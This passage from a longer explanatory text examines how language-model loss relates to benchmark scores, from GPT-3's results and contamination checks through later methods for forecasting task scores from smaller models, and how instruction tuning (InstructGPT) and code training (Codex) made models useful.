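On the first three tests, every increase in size raised the score, but the gains shrank. Up to 13 billion parameters, each doubling in size added an average of 7.5 points on TriviaQA and 7.3 on CoQA. Between 13 and 175 billion, each doubling added an average of only 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.4 on CoQA. CoQA scores had little room left to improve, since people score about 89.

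Addition scores, by contrast, rose abruptly. The three-digit score was below 1 percent in every model up to 6.7 billion parameters, so a forecaster with only those six models would have had no sign that GPT-3 would get 80 percent right. Subtraction followed the same pattern. Some of the abruptness comes from the choice of model sizes, because GPT-3 is more than 13 times as large as the next model, while no other step is larger than a factor of three. But the two-digit addition score rose from 12 to 56 percent when the number of parameters only doubled.

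All-or-nothing scoring also makes the jump look steeper. If a typical three-digit sum has a three-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently, the scores imply that the smallest model got each digit right 11 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. That rises to 21 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent for GPT-3. The conversion is rough, since one token can hold several digits, but it suggests that even per digit, most of the improvement came at the largest model sizes.

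GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. But it hadn't learned a fully general method, because its accuracy fell to 26 percent on four-digit and 9 percent on five-digit addition.

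WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one question, "outfitter" refers to someone who provided everything for a safari and to a specialist who sold boots, and the official answer is that the meanings differ. GPT-3 scored 55.3 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a model with a five-hundredth of its parameters scored 55.0, and GPT-3 scored only 49.4 on the official test set. All eight models scored zero in the zero-shot version, which is so far below chance that it probably reflects a problem with the format of the answers.

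ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one passage implies another, using questions chosen because language models find them hard. The smaller models scored at about chance. In the third round, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model's score of 48.3 percent. This might have been the start of another late jump, but one result above chance was not enough to predict how larger models would score.

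Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak at several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that the reason may be that GPT-3 reads only from left to right, which had put a network at a disadvantage in the BERT experiments. If they are right, changing the model's design might improve performance on such tasks more than lowering its loss.

### What the average hides

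Brown and colleagues also plotted the average score on 42 tests. The average rises steadily with model size, and faster for few-shot than for zero-shot. They said the plot gives a "heuristic sense" of the results and warned readers not to treat it as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark.

The last row of the table shows why the warning was needed. The average of the eight rows rises at every step, although three of the rows are nearly flat and two stay close to zero for most of the range. GPT-3's 72-point gain on three-digit addition would have raised an average over 42 tests by 1.7 points, as would a gain of 1.7 points on every test. An average score, like an average loss, can therefore be predictable even when its parts are not.

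Averages also depend on which tests researchers include. Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests. If they had written ten tests like WiC instead, the same models would have produced a flatter curve.

### Could people tell who wrote the news?

One experiment tested news writing, a task with no list of correct answers. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. They gave each model three earlier articles as examples, then one of the headlines with its subtitle, and had it write an article of about 200 words. For each model, about 80 people in the United States then judged whether articles were written by a person or a machine.

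People correctly judged 76 percent of the articles in the quiz for the smallest model, 55 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50. The decline was uneven, since people did better against the 760-million-parameter model (68 percent) than against the 350-million-parameter one (61 percent). They recognised deliberately bad articles with 86 percent accuracy, so they were paying some attention. In a second experiment with articles of about 500 words, accuracy against GPT-3 was again 52 percent.

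Training pushes a model to imitate human writing, so it makes sense that lower loss would help on this test. But the result is weak evidence of whether the articles were accurate. In the article that fooled the most people, GPT-3 reported a split in the United Methodist Church, with figures and quotations it attributed to *The Washington Post*. It had only the headline and subtitle to work from, so it had to invent the rest, and a newspaper couldn't have printed the article.

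### Test questions in the training text

GPT-3's training data covered so much of the web that it might have included some of the tests. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left many of them in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged every test question that shared a sequence of usually 8 to 13 words with the training text, and compared GPT-3's score on the remaining questions with its score on the full test.

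| Test | Share flagged | Score on all questions | Score on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| CoQA | 64% | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |

The scores come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above. Copying seems to explain almost none of the results on the three tests with smooth gains. The researchers found 132 Winograd questions in the training text, in a different format, and marked the Winograd and PIQA results as suspect. They dropped the Children's Book Test and four Wikipedia tests because the training text contained nearly all of them.

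The overlap check can flag questions that aren't compromised. In three reading tests, it flagged more than 90 percent of the questions, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage and not the question or its answer. The check can't find reworded questions. The unflagged questions might also be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many of the score differences were close to zero, and because small models, which can memorise less, showed similar differences.

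### What a few-shot score measures

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted that the scores had risen but doubted that the increase showed new intelligence. On most tasks, few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller. This suggests that much smaller models already had the abilities and that ordinary fine-tuning could bring them out.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large by 21 points on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but trailed it by 20 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 was given only 32 examples for each test, whereas BERT-Large trained on about 125,000 in total. nostalgebraist replied that this difference was often smaller than it sounds, because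 some of the tests provide only a few hundred training examples.

A second criticism is that rising few-shot scores may exaggerate how much larger models have improved at the task itself. To do well on a few-shot test, a model must work out what the researcher wants and then do it, and larger models tend to get better at both. But any single score may understate what a model can do, because it was trained to continue text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes.

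LAMBADA provides some evidence for this. When a model is tested without examples, as GPT-2 was, nothing in the prompt indicates that its answer must end the sentence. Worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent but lowered the smallest model's from 42.7 to 22.0 percent. The gap grew from 34 to 64 percentage points, so nearly half of the gap with examples reflects how well each model used the format.

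Guessing the task better is a less convincing explanation for the arithmetic results. The task should be clear after 50 solved additions, yet the 13-billion-parameter model still got 92 percent of the three-digit sums wrong. On another test, models had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with 100. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns such a task from the examples or recognises something it met in training. Getting better at working out what a request means is still useful to someone who just wants the task done.

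nostalgebraist also blamed poor prompts, the instructions and examples in the input, for some low scores, including the one on WiC. Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings for that test without success. Neither side could settle the matter from the published results, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned GPT-3. In a draft from July 2021, nostalgebraist set out two possibilities. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or making the network 500 times larger than BERT had added very little. The draft said that no one knew which.

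nostalgebraist published the draft that November with a note saying that this statement was wrong. A paper from March 2021 had introduced P-tuning, which trains the prompt on labelled examples instead of using one written by a person. With this method, GPT models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. The smaller GPT models evidently had abilities that handwritten prompts had not brought out. But nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the correction did not establish how much the extra size had added.

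Gwern had already argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the tests understated GPT-3's abilities. Bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had lowered its scores, especially on arithmetic and common sense. More importantly, the results on LAMBADA and the Penn Treebank would not lead a reader to expect what users got from the model, such as original jokes and mostly working JavaScript tutorials. Gwern proposed developing new tests for this kind of flexible writing.

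This criticism of the tests is fair, but it leaves only people's impressions as evidence for the link between loss and ability. People tend to share the best samples, and nostalgebraist objected that judging whether a model "feels smart" invites bias. If benchmarks miss the abilities that matter most, we can't forecast those abilities from a smooth curve of benchmark scores either.

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also interpreted the results differently in their published comments on the paper by Brown and colleagues, which won an award there. One called the work ground-breaking. Another found the improvements unsurprising, given how much larger the model was, and asked whether better language modelling implies numerical reasoning. A third concluded that either these models reason surprisingly well just by "crunching data" or the tests need updating.

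### The four premises after GPT-3

The GPT-3 training run most strongly supported the first premise, that loss keeps falling with scale. Within one family of models, it also supported the second premise, that lower loss brings better task performance, for most of the tasks tested. As with the BERT and GPT-2 models, size and loss changed together, so the results couldn't separate their effects.

The third premise, that the improvement is large enough at an affordable scale, held for only some tasks. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the 68.0 scored by a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. On the harder part of RACE, a set of English exams for secondary-school students, it scored 46.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0.

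Extrapolating from the GPT-2 models' scores on Natural Questions gave anything from about 10 to about 90 percent, and GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent in the few-shot setting. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, which GPT-2's had left out.

The training text mattered for translation too. GPT-2 had scored 5 BLEU translating English into French. The 350-million-parameter model in the new study was less than a quarter of GPT-2's size but scored 14.5, probably in large part because its training text contained far more French. GPT-3 scored 32.6. It trained on the same text as the 350-million-parameter model, so scale must account for much of the difference between them.

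The run could not test the fourth premise, that the performance is useful. None of the tests involved customers using the model for their work, and Brown and colleagues warned that a model this large was expensive and inconvenient to run. OpenAI began to learn what people would pay for only after it announced its API, and at that point it had not yet trained the model to follow instructions.

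## How well task scores can be forecast from loss today

Brown and colleagues learned GPT-3's test scores by training the model and testing it. Developers would rather know the scores before paying for the training, and researchers have since tried several ways to forecast a large model's scores from smaller models. They usually state the error in percentage points, so a forecast of 60 percent for a model that scores 55 percent is off by 5 points.

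Forecasts of loss can now be very accurate, but test scores are harder to forecast. The open research project Marin trained a series of language models called Delphi to study scaling, and registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was correct to within 0.2 percent and took 300 times less compute than the training run.

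### From compute straight to a score

The simplest method skips the loss. A developer trains small models with different amounts of compute, tests them, fits a curve to the scores and extends it. A group at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

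Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is 0.63 if α is 0.2. A model that scores 1 percent would then reach 5, 16, 31, 48, 63 and 75 percent with successive tenfold increases, so its score would rise slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain this shape. If an answer has n tokens and the task loss is ℓ, the score Q is roughly e^(−nℓ), so −ln Q is about nℓ. If the task loss fell towards zero as a power law, it would produce the formula above. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, and they don't claim to know why it works.

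In 2023, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to smaller models' average log pass rate and extrapolated from a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even where the average improved smoothly.

Krajewski and colleagues tested their formula on models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 tests and ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A more flexible curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on half of the tests, so the results don't show which curve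 is better to use.

These are small errors, but the distance was also short. GPT-3 took about 260 times as much compute as GPT-2.

### In two steps, through the task loss

Meta used a two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. It related compute to the models' loss on the correct answers, and then related that loss to accuracy. A developer using this method would do the following:

1. Measure the task loss ℓ of each small model and fit a scaling law, such as ℓ = E + A / C^α, where E is the lowest achievable task loss.
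2. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the accuracies: accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀))). Here g is the accuracy from guessing, ℓ₀ is the task loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.
3. Use the scaling law to forecast the large model's task loss, and put the result into the sigmoid.

The main advantage is that task loss can fall while accuracy is still no better than guessing, so even very small models provide useful data for the first step.

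This example uses invented numbers for a test with four options per question. The task loss follows ℓ = 0.40 + 1.20 / C^0.10, where C is the model's compute divided by the smallest model's compute. The sigmoid has k = 10 and ℓ₀ = 0.80.

| Compute | Task loss in nats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 25.3% |
| 100 | 1.16 | 27.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 33.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.78 | 66.3% |

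Suppose another researcher fits the same four small models with a scaling law that has no floor, ℓ = 1.60 / C^0.068. The two laws differ by at most 0.015 nats on those models, which could easily be noise. But at 100,000 times the compute, the second law gives a task loss of 0.73 nats instead of 0.78, which raises the forecast accuracy from 66 percent to 75 percent.

The sigmoid magnifies the error because it is steep near its midpoint, where a change of 0.01 nats in task loss shifts accuracy by 1.9 points. At the loss of the third model in the table, the same change shifts accuracy by only 0.2 points. A developer who checks the method on small models may therefore see much smaller errors than it will make on the large model.

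The second step adds its own error. A sigmoid with k = 8 and ℓ₀ = 0.75 also matches the small models' accuracies to within 0.7 points, but it gives a forecast of 58 percent. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.4 points, so we can't tell from the small models' scores which sigmoid is right. Depending on the scaling law and sigmoid chosen, the forecast could be from 58 to 75 percent.

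Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct formula with the two-step method on their own models. Averaged over the tests, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points, while the two-step method was off by 4.7 points when the second step used a sigmoid and 4.4 when it used a straight line. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors that compound from one step to the next. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less well on average (R² of 0.97 and 0.94, compared with 0.99), so unsuitable curves may be part of the reason.

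The direct method has a different weakness. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Only one of the four small models in the invented example would qualify, which is too few to fit a curve.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options, which a forecast of the loss on correct answers leaves out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined how researchers turn a model's probabilities into a score. Researchers start with the log probability of the correct option, then divide that option's probability by the total for all the options offered to get its share. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

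Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, for each question, how closely the result of each step in scoring followed training compute, using five model families and 12 tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 percent of questions. The correct option's share of the probability given to all the options had a correlation that high on only about 40 percent. The correlation was weaker still for whether the model got the question right. Using the Brier score, which is calculated from the same shares, did little to restore it.

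The cause is that wrong options can become more likely along with the correct one, as Du and colleagues also pointed out. If a larger model raises the correct option's probability from 4 to 8 percent and a wrong one's from 3 to 9 percent, its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest looking for scaling laws for the wrong options as well.

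Their correlations are for single questions. A test score averages the results of hundreds of questions, so some of the irregularity cancels out. Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on the same ARC-Challenge test with an average error of only 0.7 points. So a test score can be predictable even if nobody can predict which questions a larger model will get right.

### Fits on many public models

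In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided the expense of training a series of small models by using models that others had already released. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

The scores were closely related. Three numbers per model, each a weighted combination of its test scores, accounted for about 97 percent of the variation, and the first number alone accounted for nearly 80 percent. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general ability and the other two as mainly reasoning and programming.

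They then assumed two relationships. For a model in family f with training compute C,

S = θ ln C + ν,

where S is the model's set of ability numbers, and θ and ν depend on the family. The score on a harder task is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the numbers in S, with the same weights for every family. In other words, developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but a given level of ability brings the same score whoever trained the model.

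Within each family, the general ability number rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line was more than three times as steep for Meta's Llama 2 models as for the older Pythia models. Using one family to predict the other from compute alone would therefore give a badly wrong forecast.

Ruan and colleagues report that they could accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take several steps, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. However, this forecast used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, which were available only because OpenAI had already trained it. Before training a model, a developer would have to estimate those scores from earlier models in the same family. Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them against future models.

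The Delphi forecasts combine this approach with the two-step method. FriendliAI lists forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K that used both compute and data from other public models. The forecasts needed outside data because the smaller Delphi models scored no better than chance, so their results could not show how accuracy depends on loss.

A related method estimates the best score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits a sigmoid to the upper edge of about 7,000 results, so weaker models with the same compute don't lower the curve. The researchers fitted the curve to earlier generations of models and checked it against later ones.

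### Predictors that learn from past training runs

All these methods assume that scores follow a curve of a particular shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes an alternative from New York University. A small neural network called NeuNeu learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop. Its training data came from 144 runs, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks.

NeuNeu uses a model's task scores from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, rather than just the average loss. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run, with a range of uncertainty.

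On new runs, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, 44 percent lower than the 3.56 points of logistic fits, which use a sigmoid to convert average loss into accuracy. The logistic fits did worse even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. NeuNeu also predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the logistic fits. Its ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the true scores contained 78 percent.

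The researchers attribute about 90 percent of the improvement to following the earlier scores with a flexible model, and only about 10 percent to the token probabilities. A version trained with averages instead of the individual probabilities did worse on eight of ten well-known tests than a version that received only the scores. Once a forecaster has early scores from a run, the average loss seems to add little.

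NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a training run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start the run. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue. The comparison with the logistic fits is slightly uneven because only NeuNeu used the new run's early scores.

General-purpose language models can also forecast training curves. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them the first 20 percent of a training curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of its code. They scored forecasts for 682 real runs on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means perfect. On loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 of the best curve-fitting method. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for curve fitting. No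 method could reliably predict which runs would fail. The study tested forecasts of loss and reward, so it doesn't show that language models can predict benchmark scores.

### What fixed training data makes possible

Loss is a better guide to ability when models have trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* provides the most extensive evidence, from more than 6,000 saved model versions. The researchers converted the loss on general text into the loss on a task's correct answers with the formula

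task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

They then changed the models' design and training to see what would shift the curve. Switching to a different training collection had a large effect, and even removing duplicate documents from a collection shifted the curve slightly. Model size, context length and the training algorithm's settings made little or no difference. The researchers were surprised that replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network, also made little or no difference. Changing the tokenizer usually had a small effect.

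So two models trained on the same data with the same text loss should have nearly the same task loss, even if their designs differ. Accuracy must still be predicted from task loss. In the same study, Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, although their task loss followed the curve.

In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues state a stronger version, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models trained on the same data with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. They assume this and cite *LLMs on the Line* for it, but that study measured task loss, not accuracy. Du and colleagues provide better support. Their models trained on the same text and had nearly the same accuracy whenever their loss was the same.

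Researchers can use the correspondence between loss and task scores to compare designs. If one design has lower loss than another on the same data, they can expect better task scores from it without forecasting any particular score.

The link between loss and task scores can fail when the mix of training data changes, even if the sources stay the same. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same web pages, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on BBH, which tests reasoning. Public models with equal loss on a test's text also scored differently on BBH and MMLU.

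Ge and colleagues responded by weighting some tokens more than others when averaging the loss. They trained a scoring layer to choose the weights so that the weighted loss, passed through a sigmoid, would match the test scores of known models. On held-out models, the typical error was about 3 points. This supports the idea that an average loss hides information about particular abilities. Learning the weights, though, requires test scores from many existing models.

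### One set of results, two conclusions

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same experiments. Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. In 2024 they reported that scores on individual tasks could be hard to predict, but that the average score over many tasks followed a clear trend with loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether the score on each of the 46 tasks followed a straight line once the loss had been transformed by a simple formula. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

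Both findings can be true because average scores can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks do not, as happened with GPT-3. A developer comparing two training plans may need only the average, but someone who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do a particular task can't rely on it.

The 39 percent figure could understate or overstate how predictable task scores are. A sudden jump counts as a failure because it isn't a straight line, though a sigmoid might describe it well. And a close fit to existing models doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a larger one.

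Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, the test of conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored better for the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

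How researchers run a test can have a similar effect. Ten of the 46 tasks also appeared in another group's study, and on three of them the trend looked different. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the other study, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on one. They don't conclude that forecasting is impossible, and they say better methods might remove some of the difficulties. Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic, but acknowledge that their own results depend on the data, the test and the way they trained their models.

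### When small models score zero

Scores on hard tests are especially difficult to forecast because small models get almost everything wrong, so their scores show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) proposed making the test easier in small steps by giving models part of a worked solution, either its beginning or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token.

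With enough help, even small models solve some problems. The researchers fitted one curve to all the scores,

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. L and A are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits, and F is the score that models get before they start to improve. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers entered its size and set H to zero.

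They tried this on the Delphi models and GSM8K. The fit used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, which solved almost none of the problems unaided. It forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute.

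Across several model families and three hard tests, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. In the most extreme case, a standard sigmoid fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger one would score near 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the researchers chose cases in which some models scored zero, and these give a standard fit the least information. The method also needs a correct, readable solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve. All the models already existed, so the researchers knew the true scores when they developed the method.

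### What successful forecasts have in common

Accurate forecasts mostly come from models that share their training data and design, on tests where the smaller models already score better than random guessing.

| Condition | When it holds | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Several training runs at most sizes | Average error of 3.3 points for Delphi on GSM8K, with hints from a stronger model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 10.2 points with one run at each size |
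| Training data that covers the skill | Error of 1.7 points on HumanEval for models trained partly on code (Krajewski and colleagues) | Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and mathematics, leaving no trend to fit |
| A wide range of losses | A visible trend on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions (Lourie and colleagues) | No visible trend in a study whose models had similar losses |
| A new model similar to the earlier ones | Logistic fits work best on repeat runs with a new random seed (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | About four times the error on models with different data, sizes and designs |

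Repeated runs matter because a forecast magnifies noise. In the invented two-step example, a difference of 0.015 nats between two fits changed the forecast by 9 points. If each size has only one run, an unlucky random seed can easily cause an error that large.

Most of the public evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest run in the Apple study used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and the largest Delphi model used about a third. GPT-4 was far larger, but OpenAI's published successful forecast was for an average over selected problems from one programming test. That result gives little evidence of how accurately a developer could forecast a wide range of abilities at that scale.

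Krajewski and colleagues also tested their models straight after pretraining. They point out that later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, can change its scores and may require different formulas.

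## From ability to usefulness: what pretraining loss does not count

Even a perfect forecast of test scores from pretraining loss would not show whether people want to use the model. The scaling bet's fourth premise is that they will, and OpenAI began collecting evidence on it in June 2020, when it let customers send GPT-3 their own requests.

### People preferred a model a hundredth of the size

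GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories. This was a reasonable prediction of text, because a web page with one writing exercise often has several.

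Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, changed this behaviour through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses.
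3. The fine-tuned model responded to 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the results. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.

For each pair of responses, the reward model's loss is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is its score for the response the contractor preferred, r₂ its score for the other, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Like pretraining loss, this is a cross-entropy loss, but it measures how well the model predicts a person's choice rather than the next token of a text.

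The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The Kaplan law for compute gives a pretraining loss of about 2.25 nats for the smaller model and 1.76 for GPT-3, so the contractors preferred the model with a loss about half a nat higher. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 had worked examples in its input.

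The tuning also took little compute. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop-days to tune, compared with the 3,640 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Under the Kaplan law, another 60 petaflop-days of pretraining would have lowered the loss by about 0.001 nats.

The judges were contractors, not the customers who had written the prompts, and they agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Many of the prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and when the judges were contractors who had supplied none of the training data.

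### How a better assistant can be a worse predictor

The invented figures below show what can happen to the loss when a model learns to answer requests like the one about the frog.

| What follows the request | Share of web pages | Pretrained model's probability | Tuned model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| A story | 30% | 30% | 97% |
| Something else | 10% | 10% | 1% |
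| **Average loss on web pages, in nats** | | **0.90** | **2.82** |

The pretrained model matches the web exactly, so no model can have a lower loss on this choice. Yet it writes the story less than a third of the time. Any change that makes it write the story more often raises its loss on these pages. But post-training need not change the loss if it affects only how the model responds to inputs that never occur on web pages, such as a special chat format.

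Ouyang and colleagues found signs of this conflict. After reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They then added training steps that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This reversed most of the drop in test scores but had little effect on which responses the contractors preferred.

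Loss was a poor guide to people's ratings even when it was measured on text written by the contractors. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' responses, its loss on held-out responses began to rise after one pass through the data. People's ratings kept improving with further passes, so the researchers used 16. This may be because the loss penalises a model for assigning too much probability to one wording, which matters little to a reader if that wording is good.

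Standard tests also covered only part of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks with instructions added. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to this model 78 percent of the time.

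Much of what InstructGPT could do still came from pretraining. It answered questions about computer code and often followed instructions in languages other than English, although its tuning data contained very little of either.

### Codex and the value of predicting code

With OpenAI's Codex, better text prediction led more directly to a product. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. The objective was still to predict the next token.

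The loss on unseen code followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / 5.92 × 10⁷)^−0.13.

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has 0.74 times the loss. Loss falls more slowly on web text, where Kaplan and colleagues found a factor of 0.84. The formula gives a loss of roughly 0.81 nats for a model with 300 million parameters and 0.50 nats for one with 12 billion.

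Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 programming problems in HumanEval to test Codex, a group of GPT models with extra training on code. A solution counts only if it passes a set of automatic checks. With one attempt per problem, the 300-million-parameter Codex solved 13.2 percent and the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 percent. Between these sizes, the pass rate rose along a smooth S-shaped curve. GPT models without the extra training on code solved almost none of the problems.

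The relevant loss here was the loss on code. Starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster than starting from scratch but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve the results. They suggested that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training on general text no longer affected the results.

A version of Codex powers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. The most likely continuation of a file is often what the programmer wants next, so Copilot needed less post-training than a general assistant would. Users can ignore a bad suggestion, as they could with the earlier tools built on GPT-2. HumanEval doesn't measure how much time good suggestions save.

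### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Codex solved 70.2 percent of HumanEval problems at least once when given 100 attempts at each. A programmer without automatic checks would have to find a correct attempt by hand. Reinforcement learning can use such occasional successes to make a model succeed more reliably.

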